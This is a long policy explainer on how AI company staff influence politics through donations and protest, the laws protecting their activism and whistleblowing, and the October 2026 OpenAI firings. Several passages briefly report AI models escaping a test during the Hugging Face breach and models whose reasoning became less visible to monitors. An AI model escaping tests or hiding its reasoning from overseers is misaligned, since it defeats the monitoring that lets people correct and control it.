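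OpenAI's leaders have seen how much staff loyalty can matter. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. But conditions were ideal for such a threat, because nearly everyone agreed, Microsoft had promised them jobs, and their shares would probably have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. A dispute about a state liability bill is unlikely to unite 90% of a company.

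Executives can also make it riskier to speak up. Fried and Mills interpreted OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. Dismissals could discourage other critics, but they could also make employees who had stayed out of the argument trust executives less.

### Lobbyists whose own experts disagree

A state legislator usually can't check a technical claim about AI, such as whether a developer can reliably test if a model can help someone make biological weapons, and so has to decide whom to believe. A lobbyist who says a requirement is unworkable is much less credible if the company's own engineers say they could meet it.

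The OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 statement for SB 1047 were credible when they wrote that companies could feasibly test for the worst dangers. But their point did not answer OpenAI's main objection, which was to regulation by the states, and a machine learning researcher has no special authority on federalism.

Belfield also explains AI researchers' influence by describing them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whom policymakers consult because of what they know. On this account, such experts have the most influence at early, technical stages of policymaking and when they form cohesive coalitions. AI policy was at that stage in 2020. Since then it has become an expensive election issue, and members of Congress now have strong reasons of their own to pick a side. Researchers' influence is probably still greatest on details, such as what an auditor should examine.

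Outsiders often supply some of the pressure. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper on how AI companies make decisions, which credits both workers and the media with changing the position of Google's managers on Project Maven. Workers first leaked information about the project to the press. On police use of facial recognition, research by nonprofits encouraged workers and investors to object, and this, together with the 2020 protests against racism, led several competing companies to change their practices. It is very hard to say how much the staff contributed in cases like these, because journalists or campaigners might have succeeded without them.

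Disagreement between staff and executives also makes a company a less reliable partner. According to Fried and Mills, policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. Fried and Mills also reported that any deal the companies reach, with the Trump administration or with each other, will have to satisfy the top scientists. An official who knows this may hesitate to make concessions to an executive who might be unable to keep a promise.

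But a rebellious staff can also help an executive in negotiations. A chief executive who tells the Pentagon that researchers would never accept a demand is much more convincing after they have publicly revolted. Fried and Mills reported that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Since Dario Amodei was refusing the same uses that staff objected to, their resistance may have strengthened his position.

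Staff have the least effect on a company's credibility when they ask for something vague or something the company already supports. Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" on the day of its release. Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the company had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous work. Lawmakers heard the same message from Anthropic's researchers and its leaders, so no one at the company had to give way.

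### Staff who stop paying into the company PAC

Employees who dislike how their company's PAC spends its money can stop giving. Zhao Li, the political scientist who commented on the OpenAI donations for Mission Local, has studied this in several papers.

*How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (Li, 2018) found that donors with partisan preferences held back money when their political action committee (PAC) gave to politicians of the other party. This result came from a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over the same period. A survey of company PAC donors found that they knew how their PAC divided its money between the parties, and an experiment within the survey produced the same reaction. Donors' holding back may help explain why PACs give far less than the law allows.

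AnthroPAC gives to both parties, but many of its donors personally support Democrats. Li's result implies that some of these donors will give less in the next cycle, unless they value access to Republican offices enough to pay for it.

The attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 gave researchers a much larger test. That day 147 Republican members of Congress, known as the objectors, voted against certifying the presidential election result, and companies came under pressure to stop funding them. *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and DiSalvo 2022) examines 280 Fortune 500 companies whose PACs had previously given to objectors.

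| Company's response | Companies | More likely if employees lean Democratic? | Gifts to objectors by September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop giving to objectors | 36 | Yes | Almost none |
| Pause all federal giving | 87 | No clear link | Gradually resumed |
| No change announced | 157 | Comparison group | No promise to keep |

The companies with more Democratic employees made the more specific promise, and they kept it. But the employees' politics predicted that promise only when Li and DiSalvo left out the politics of the company's PAC and of its Twitter followers. With all three in the model, only the Twitter measure, which partly reflects customers, remained statistically significant. Companies with liberal staff tend to have liberal customers too, so we can't tell from this study which group the executives were listening to.

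The promises also cost the objectors little. Li and DiSalvo estimated that objectors lost an average of about $47,875 each over the 2021–22 election cycle, enough to win roughly 409 votes.

Li's later working paper, *Can Employees Shape Corporate Political Responsibility in an Era of Democratic Backsliding?*, extends the test to all 803 US listed companies with active PACs and to the end of 2022. It compares companies in the same industry and quarter, before and after the attack. Li estimated each workforce's politics from employees' donations over the previous decade.

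After the attack, the average PAC gave to at least one objector in about half of all quarters. A company's PAC was about 18 percentage points less likely to give to an objector in a given quarter if the share of its donating employees who gave to Democrats was one standard deviation (about 23 points) higher. A similar increase in the share who gave to Republicans who had certified the result reduced the likelihood by about 9 points, so the effect was not simply partisan.

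Several further checks make this the best evidence that staff can shape a company's political spending:

- In the last quarter of 2020, before the attack, companies with different kinds of staff did not differ in this way.
- The effect was as strong in 2022 as in 2021.
- It was stronger for objectors whose bills the company had previously lobbied on, so companies were giving up useful access.
- Companies with more Democratic staff also became less likely to give from their own funds to the Republican Attorneys General Association, which does not rely on employees' donations.

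Li had expected companies to keep paying the politicians they needed most, but the third result contradicts that. The last result suggests that employees had some influence even where they could not withhold their own money.

The paper has weaker evidence on whether ordinary staff or their bosses mattered. Executives' politics and other employees' politics each predicted the change when Li tested them separately. When Li tested them together, only the executives' effect remained clearly different from zero, but the two groups' politics are so similar that the data can't separate them well. Li also acknowledges that employees aren't randomly assigned to companies, and that staff influence is easier to find in PAC gifts because employees pay for them and can see where they go.

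Business as a whole kept funding the objectors. In *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy*, the campaign group CREW counted more than $174 million that over 2,000 company and industry PACs gave to objectors and politicians it groups with them. This total shows that the differences Li found between companies did little to change the overall flow of money. It doesn't contradict Li's finding, because it includes trade associations and newer members of Congress.

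### Staff who follow their chief executive

Executives also influence their employees' politics, and there is at least as much evidence for that. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2017) examined donations by employees of S&P 1500 companies from 1999 to 2014. Employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates.

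Employees and chief executives might share an interest in the same politicians, so the study examined what happened when a chief executive left. If the successor supported different candidates, employees tended to shift their donations to them. This held even when the previous chief executive had retired or died, which makes it unlikely that a change in the company's fortunes caused both the departure and the shift in donations. The effect was five times larger at companies that reported spending money to tell employees whom to support. At Murray Energy, a coal company, 95.5% of employee donations to the chief executive's chosen candidates arrived within a week of his appeal.

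The data couldn't show whether employees had learned something useful from their chief executive or felt pressured to give. The study also covers only donors.

*How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2021) found a similar pattern for company PACs. Across 12,737 US public companies from 2003 to 2018, 16.7% of employee donations went to candidates whom the employer's PAC also supported, and both executives and rank-and-file staff gave more to those candidates. The rest went to other candidates, so most donors still chose for themselves most of the time.

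These studies make the pattern at Anthropic harder to interpret. Amodei, the chief executive, and his staff both funded Public First, as Babenko and colleagues would predict if he were influencing them. The same pattern would appear if people joined Anthropic because they already agreed with him. Simple imitation is less likely because Daniel Ziegler's gifts to Dream NYC began in 2025, before Amodei gave $1 million, and the filing that revealed Amodei's gift came out after his employees had made theirs, although colleagues could have heard about it at work.

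OpenAI is the exception, because its staff donated in opposition to Brockman, the best-known political donor in its management. He isn't the chief executive, so the case doesn't exactly match the design of the 2017 study. The threefold figure is an average over many elections, most of them unrelated to the donors' work.

A frontier developer could easily lose more if its researchers walked out than it would gain from a friendlier member of Congress. Shareholders may still have reason to prefer that executives resist their staff. The 2020 version of the study by Fedaseyeu and co-authors found that share prices did significantly better when candidates supported by the chief executive won than when candidates supported by employees won. Investors in publicly traded AI companies will probably make this argument, but it leaves out the risk of losing researchers.

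### Where AI companies differ from the companies in these studies

The clearest evidence of staff influence concerns company PACs, and OpenAI doesn't have one. Brockman was spending his own fortune, so employees couldn't cut off the money by cancelling payroll deductions. If staff made him stop, they must have done it through the threat of departures, the loss of trust or the damage to the company's reputation in Washington. There is less research on how these pressures work at ordinary companies.

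Political scientists also count every donating employee equally when they estimate a company's politics. At a frontier developer, a few dozen researchers may matter more to executives than thousands of other employees. A company could therefore change its position on AI regulation because thirty influential researchers care about it, even if most of the staff don't. Equal weighting and surveys of the whole workforce would both miss this.

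AI researchers also know a great deal about the subject of their dispute, such as whether a model is dangerous or a safety test works, whereas an accountant at a retailer has no special knowledge of certifying an election. Executives may therefore learn something from the researchers' objections, and lawmakers have more reason to listen to them. This should make AI staff more influential on technical questions than the January 6 results suggest, but not much more influential on whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

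January 6 was also unusual because hundreds of companies faced the same question in the same week, and each could satisfy its critics by withholding a few thousand dollars from some politicians. A developer's position on an AI bill can affect its whole business, so executives have much more reason to resist employee pressure. But a researcher who leaves an AI company may take valuable knowledge to a direct competitor, which few of the employees in Li's data could have done.

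There are also too few frontier developers to repeat Li's analysis on them. With 803 companies, a researcher can compare similar firms whose employees have different politics. The five or six frontier developers differ in their founders, business models and relationships with the government, and any of these differences could explain why one changed its position and another did not.

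## What may an employer forbid, and what protects the staff?

In much of the United States, executives who don't want to give way to their researchers can legally try to silence them. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Most private employees also work "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason that no statute forbids. Staff who speak up are protected only where a statute covers what they did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which protects political activity better than most states.

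### Pressure to give money

Federal campaign law mainly protects employees who don't want to donate. A company PAC may not use money obtained through force, job discrimination, financial reprisals or threats of these, and a company may not make donations a condition of employment. An FEC regulation also forbids a company to make people donate to, or raise money for, any candidate or political committee, not just its own PAC, by threatening their jobs or pay. A manager who told an engineer to donate to the company's favourite super PAC or lose her bonus would break that rule.

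Threats are rarely that explicit. The request may come from the person who writes the engineer's performance review, so whenever the company asks her for PAC money, it must tell her that she can refuse without reprisal.

Federal campaign law forbids a company from punishing an employee for refusing to fund its PAC, but not for donating to a candidate it dislikes, such as Alex Bores. Any protection for those donations comes from state law.

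### Political activity outside work

Section 1101 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to have any policy that keeps employees out of politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 forbids them to use the threat of dismissal to make employees take up or abandon a political cause. Managers have the same protection as junior staff. A violation is a misdemeanour. A company can be fined up to $5,000, and the employee can sue for damages.

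In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. An engineer who campaigns for an AI bill therefore probably has the same protection as one who campaigns for a candidate. But she would have to show that the company fired her over politics. In 2015 a federal judge ruled for Morgan Stanley, which had dismissed a financial adviser after he won a seat on a county board. The judge reasoned that the firm objected to the conflict with his job, not to his politics. An AI company could try the same argument against a researcher who advises a candidate on AI law.

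New York law protects less political activity. Section 201-d of the state's Labor Law covers running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group, but only if the employee does so outside working hours, off the employer's premises and without its equipment. An engineer who knocked on doors for Bores on a Saturday was protected, but a colleague who wrote posts that day in favour of the RAISE Act, without mentioning any candidate, probably wasn't.

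Section 201-d also does not protect activity that creates a material conflict with the employer's trade secrets or business interests, and an AI company might claim that any campaign for a stricter AI law creates such a conflict. People with an individual contract for unique professional services can also lose the protection if the contract limits what they do off duty. A few researchers with very large pay packages might fit that description.

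### Acting together over working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover political action. Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter attacking a state anti-union measure and a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The court ruled that the company could not stop them from distributing it in non-working areas on their own time, but added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected.

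AI staff who campaign together for whistleblower protection are in much the same position as the Eastex workers, because the law they want would change their own terms of employment. Staff who want audits because a model might help someone make a pathogen have a much weaker claim to legal protection, because their concern is for the public.

Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they criticise the company's products. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An engineer who calls a model dangerous without connecting the danger to working conditions could be lawfully dismissed for the same reason.

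The act doesn't protect supervisors, who have real authority to hire, discipline or direct other employees, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. Many team leads are therefore unprotected, probably including some of the researchers whom executives listen to most. Directing AI agents doesn't make a researcher a supervisor, because agents aren't employees.

### Warning about danger

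SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the claim and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, a list that does not include journalists or outside safety groups.

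Once an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to their directors every quarter.

In LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, the weak points are mostly about scope:

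- A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.
- The law applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so.

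The last point leaves staff at other companies less certain of their position, though some of those companies may have passed the threshold since. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the protections are narrow partly because late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people eligible.

The Hugging Face breach shows how high the threshold is. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from House Democrats that cited the New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If OpenAI had punished the two employees, SB 53 would probably have protected them only if they could reasonably have expected a disaster on that scale or had spotted a violation of the transparency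 rules.

In the U.S. Senate, the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), with support from both parties. It would protect contractors and former employees, and would cover reports of any failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. Staff could make these reports to any member of Congress. A worker who won a case would get the job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

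The bill still wouldn't protect someone who went to the press after every other route had failed. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, wants to add that protection and a ban on confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting. Voiding a waiver helps an employee who gets to court, but many people would read the agreement and say nothing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

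Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One researcher, four acts

Suppose a safety researcher works in San Francisco for a developer that SB 53 covers. She gives $7,000 to the author of an AI bill, uses X to criticise her company's lobbying, briefs a state legislator's aide, and sends an internal test report to a safety nonprofit. A colleague in the New York office does the same.

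| Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Donates to the candidate | Protected | Probably protected |
| Criticises the company's lobbying | Probably protected | Probably not |
| Briefs the aide using public information | Probably protected | Probably not |
| Tells the aide about an unreported danger | Uncertain | Probably protected |
| Sends the internal report to the nonprofit | Not protected | Not protected |

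The donation is the safest act. The post is reasonably safe in California if she writes it on her own time, from her own account, and doesn't claim to speak for the company. She can say where she works, but the company could lawfully fire her for revealing unpublished test results, whatever her politics.

Using company equipment for political activity is a separate risk. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may generally bar employees from using work email for personal purposes, provided they don't single out protected activity. An FEC regulation treats up to an hour a week of campaign volunteering at the office as incidental, so it doesn't count as a company contribution, but the company can still forbid it.

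The meeting with the aide is political activity as long as the researcher sticks to public information and her general expertise. If she describes an unreported incident, she has to rely on whistleblower law for protection. California's general statute, section 1102.5, protects reports of lawbreaking to a government agency, or to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. A report to an aide of a committee investigating AI companies would be covered, but a report to an aide drafting a bill might not be.

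New York protects employees who give warnings more strongly than California does, but it protects their political activity less. Its whistleblower law, section 740, counts legislators and their employees as public bodies and covers substantial dangers to public health as well as lawbreaking, though employees must normally try to tell their employer first.

Either of them could be fired for sending the report to the nonprofit, even if the report is alarming and the nonprofit keeps it secret. If the San Francisco researcher had instead sent it to the attorney general because it showed the company breaking its published safety framework, state law would protect her. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would also shield her from a trade-secret suit if she disclosed it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

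Someone who does all four things is in a weak position, because the company can cite the document and say the rest was irrelevant. She would then have to prove otherwise from records the company holds.

### What the companies tell their staff

OpenAI has the clearest published policy. Its June statement on political advocacy lets employees donate to and advise candidates, campaigns and political organisations in a personal capacity, as long as they speak for themselves. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly described employees' donations as those of private citizens.

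Google and Meta have been more concerned about arguments in the office. In August 2019, Google's community guidelines discouraged staff from disrupting the workday with heated political debates, and in 2022 Meta told employees not to discuss divisive subjects such as abortion and gun rights at work. California's political-activity law mostly covers what employees do as citizens, so rules like these are probably lawful if managers apply them evenly.

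OpenAI's statement covers donating, advising and speaking, but not how safety researchers should deal with outside safety organisations. Four months later, the company dismissed three people in a dispute over dealings with such organisations.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company did not say what the information was.

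All three fired employees had criticised the industry in public a few weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes posts from September in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% and Wang called speeding towards self-improving AI dangerous. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

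The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

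Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three denied ever giving such information to anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The proposal asked companies not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't see. Korbak also had an official reason to be in touch with Greenblatt, because Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, ran that investigation and had hired Greenblatt to help.

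On October 8 the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

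Korbak gave his own account on X on October 8, the day before the research leaders' note. He said OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

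The explanation is least clear for Wang. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access. She added that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and the other reasons are still not public.

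Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It took no action against the three when they posted their criticisms, and acted only after a leak about model design, one of its most closely guarded secrets. Julie Steele, who had also called publicly for companies to slow down, was not among those dismissed. A search for the leaker would have reached these researchers even if nobody minded their opinions, because the staff who talk most to outside safety groups also tend to worry most.

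Two dismissals at OpenAI raise doubts about how it treats staff who voice concerns. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). He also says the company used the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies.

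*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, which made the company look worse, and suggests that OpenAI may have learned to say less. That is a plausible explanation for the company's silence, but so is employers' usual reluctance to discuss why they fired someone.

California's SB 53 doesn't protect the researchers' messages to Greenblatt, however careful they were. It might protect Korbak's and Balesni's warnings to their superiors, if the two had reasonable cause to believe that unmonitorable models posed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and it would need much more detail than it has given the public. Section 980 of the state's Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding to see employees' personal messages, but it exempts misconduct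 investigations, so the phone checks were probably lawful.

The case is poor evidence about political giving. Neither side has connected the dismissals to donations or to any bill, and there is no report that OpenAI has punished the staff who funded opponents of Greg Brockman's super PAC. It is better evidence about the risk of working closely with outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, few current employees would confirm it under their own names.

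The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to push METR out. So far that hasn't happened. In late October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked him to explain by November 13 what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. Individual members can make such requests, but only a committee can issue a subpoena, and Republicans controlled the committees until January.

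The dismissed researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic wrote such rules in October, when it agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. Under these rules, Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model architectures.

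## Is it good for public policy when AI insiders fund politics?

California law protects an engineer's donation to a candidate better than almost anything else she might do to influence AI policy, but people who want the same AI laws disagree about whether such donations benefit the public.

Most arguments in favour of staff giving apply better to small gifts than to large ones. A $7,000 donation to a campaign is subject to a cap, and the public can look it up. Peter Lofgren, the Anthropic employee who gave almost $1 million to the Public First super PAC, faced no cap, and voters learned of his gift only after the New York primary.

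### What insiders know

Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people building AI have "the greatest visibility into current risks and capabilities" and are worried. The Hugging Face breach supports her point. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the company's models escaped a test, and no outsider could have given that warning.

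A donation doesn't pass on what the donor knows, though. The warning was useful because it described a specific fault that somebody could check, whereas a gift to a super PAC pays for advertising, usually about something else. Wimbish, a journalist at The American Prospect, reported that Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 on its first two videos, which were about how much AI billionaires wanted Alex Bores to lose. The message may have been good, but it would have taught voters little about what researchers had seen at work.

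Insiders also notice some dangers more readily than others. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing harms, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. Her criticism fits the donations fairly well, since the candidates staff favoured were best known for laws about catastrophic risk. Staff have also objected to military work, but mostly through letters.

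### Giving against the employer

People rarely fund political efforts that make things harder for their own employer, so others have reason to listen when they do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the largest donor on OpenAI's staff, told WIRED that giving to Guardrails was an "easy" decision because it was resisting Greg Brockman and other technology billionaires. Revanur saw such gifts as a good sign for OpenAI because they suggested that employees felt free to oppose their leaders openly.

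This argument applies to only a small part of the money. Anthropic staff gave about four-fifths of the recorded total from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff, and the company also favors stricter rules. Even at OpenAI, staff who opposed Brockman's super PAC were less clearly opposing the company once it began endorsing state bills.

### The capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to control them for their own benefit. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of it on October 14, 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found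 the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

Sacks theorizes that Anthropic frightens politicians into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which drives out startups and open-source developers. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he may have his own reasons to want light rules for startups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He had also told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, so the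 exemption was partly a defence against this charge.

The exemption answers the objection well for startups but less well for companies just above the line. Suppose, purely for illustration, that complying with such a law, including paying an auditor, costs $10 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its revenue, while a rival with revenue of $500 million would pay 2%, or 130 times as large a share. That probably wouldn't sink a company that spends far more on computing, but the burden would still be heaviest for the companies trying to catch up.

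The law's other threshold, for computing power, gives Sacks a little more support. According to LawAI in January 2026, the law Anthropic had backed clearly bound its rivals OpenAI and xAI but less clearly bound Anthropic. But Anthropic has since asked for much stricter rules that would apply to its own strongest models, including a government power to block dangerous releases.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, with models queuing for approval while China went ahead. Kahn replied that large restaurant chains also find food safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is limited because anyone with a modest loan can open a restaurant, while only a handful of companies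 can afford to train a frontier model. But Sacks's complaint about queues doesn't apply to the state laws that staff have defended, because none of them requires approval before release.

Some people who want more regulation also suspect the companies of steering it. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were offering to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab, so he has a professional interest in who does the audits. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, thought the companies' talk of danger was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act. Unlike Sacks, who fears that Anthropic will get too much regulation passed, Kokotajlo fears that the companies will end up with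 too little.

### Would the donors' shares gain?

Staff usually hold shares in their employer, so the charge of regulatory capture could apply to them personally, depending on which measure they support. Nobody has measured these effects, so the table's last column is a judgement.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Likely effect on a frontier developer's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Large developers | Slight loss |
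| Annual audits (Illinois's SB 315) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Slight loss, bigger for the smallest of them |
| Government power to block a release | Developers of the strongest models | Loss, unless rivals wait longer |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Chipmakers and Chinese labs | Gain |
| Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download | Developers that release them | Gain |

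Staff gave most of their money to support legislators who wrote state transparency and reporting laws, which probably lowered the value of their shares a little. Measures that would raise that value feature more in the companies' own lobbying than in staff donations. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that labs which keep their models closed stand to benefit from the scrutiny. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

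Chip controls are a partial exception. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Public First's Republican super PAC, which ran ads supporting a senator who wants to keep advanced chips away from China. Anthropic would gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, though Amodei says the company has also given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Even when a law would raise the share price, a typical donor could expect to lose money by giving to support it. Suppose an engineer owns $10 million of shares in Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, and a law would raise the company's value by 1%. She would gain $100,000 if the law passed. To recoup a $7,000 donation, she would need it to raise the law's chance of passing by at least 7 percentage points, and no single gift of that size has that much effect.

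The same calculation gives a very different result for the company. If the law raised Anthropic's value by 1%, shareholders would gain $9.65 billion, so the company's $40 million gift to Public First Action would pay for itself by raising the law's chances by about 0.4 percentage points. Financial self-interest is therefore a plausible motive for a company's donations, but it doesn't explain its engineers' donations well.

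Owning shares can still bias someone who never does this calculation. An engineer with most of her savings in one company will find it easy to believe that the world is safer if that company stays ahead, and she may prefer laws that fit that belief.

### Gifts the public can see

Defenders of staff giving can fairly say that anyone can look up an engineer's gift to Bores, while Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors. But Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, doesn't name its staff donors either, as HR NEWS noted.

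Tax law encourages employees with valuable shares to give through nonprofits, where their donations are less visible. In a correction to its article on direct donations, Transformer explained that someone who gives stock to a nonprofit, including a 501(c)(4), avoids the capital gains tax she would owe if she sold it first. Campaign donations get no such benefit. For example, an engineer with $100,000 of shares that cost her almost nothing, facing a 30% tax on the gain, could sell them and give about $70,000 to a super PAC, which would publish her name. She could instead give all $100,000 of shares to a 501(c)(4) without the public learning of it.

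This matters more as the companies go public, because shares are easier to give away once people can trade them. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Fortune (2026). The public record of staff giving will probably become less complete in the next election cycle, as the donors become richer.

### Rich donors against richer ones

Frontier developers often pay employees in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions, and Transformer reported that many employees have pledged to donate much of their pay. Google and SpaceX workers gave millions in the 2024 elections, but their giving was less narrowly focused on rules for their own industry. A nurse who disagrees with an AI researcher about audits has the same vote but can't afford to fund political mailings, such as one to Manhattan, to promote her view.

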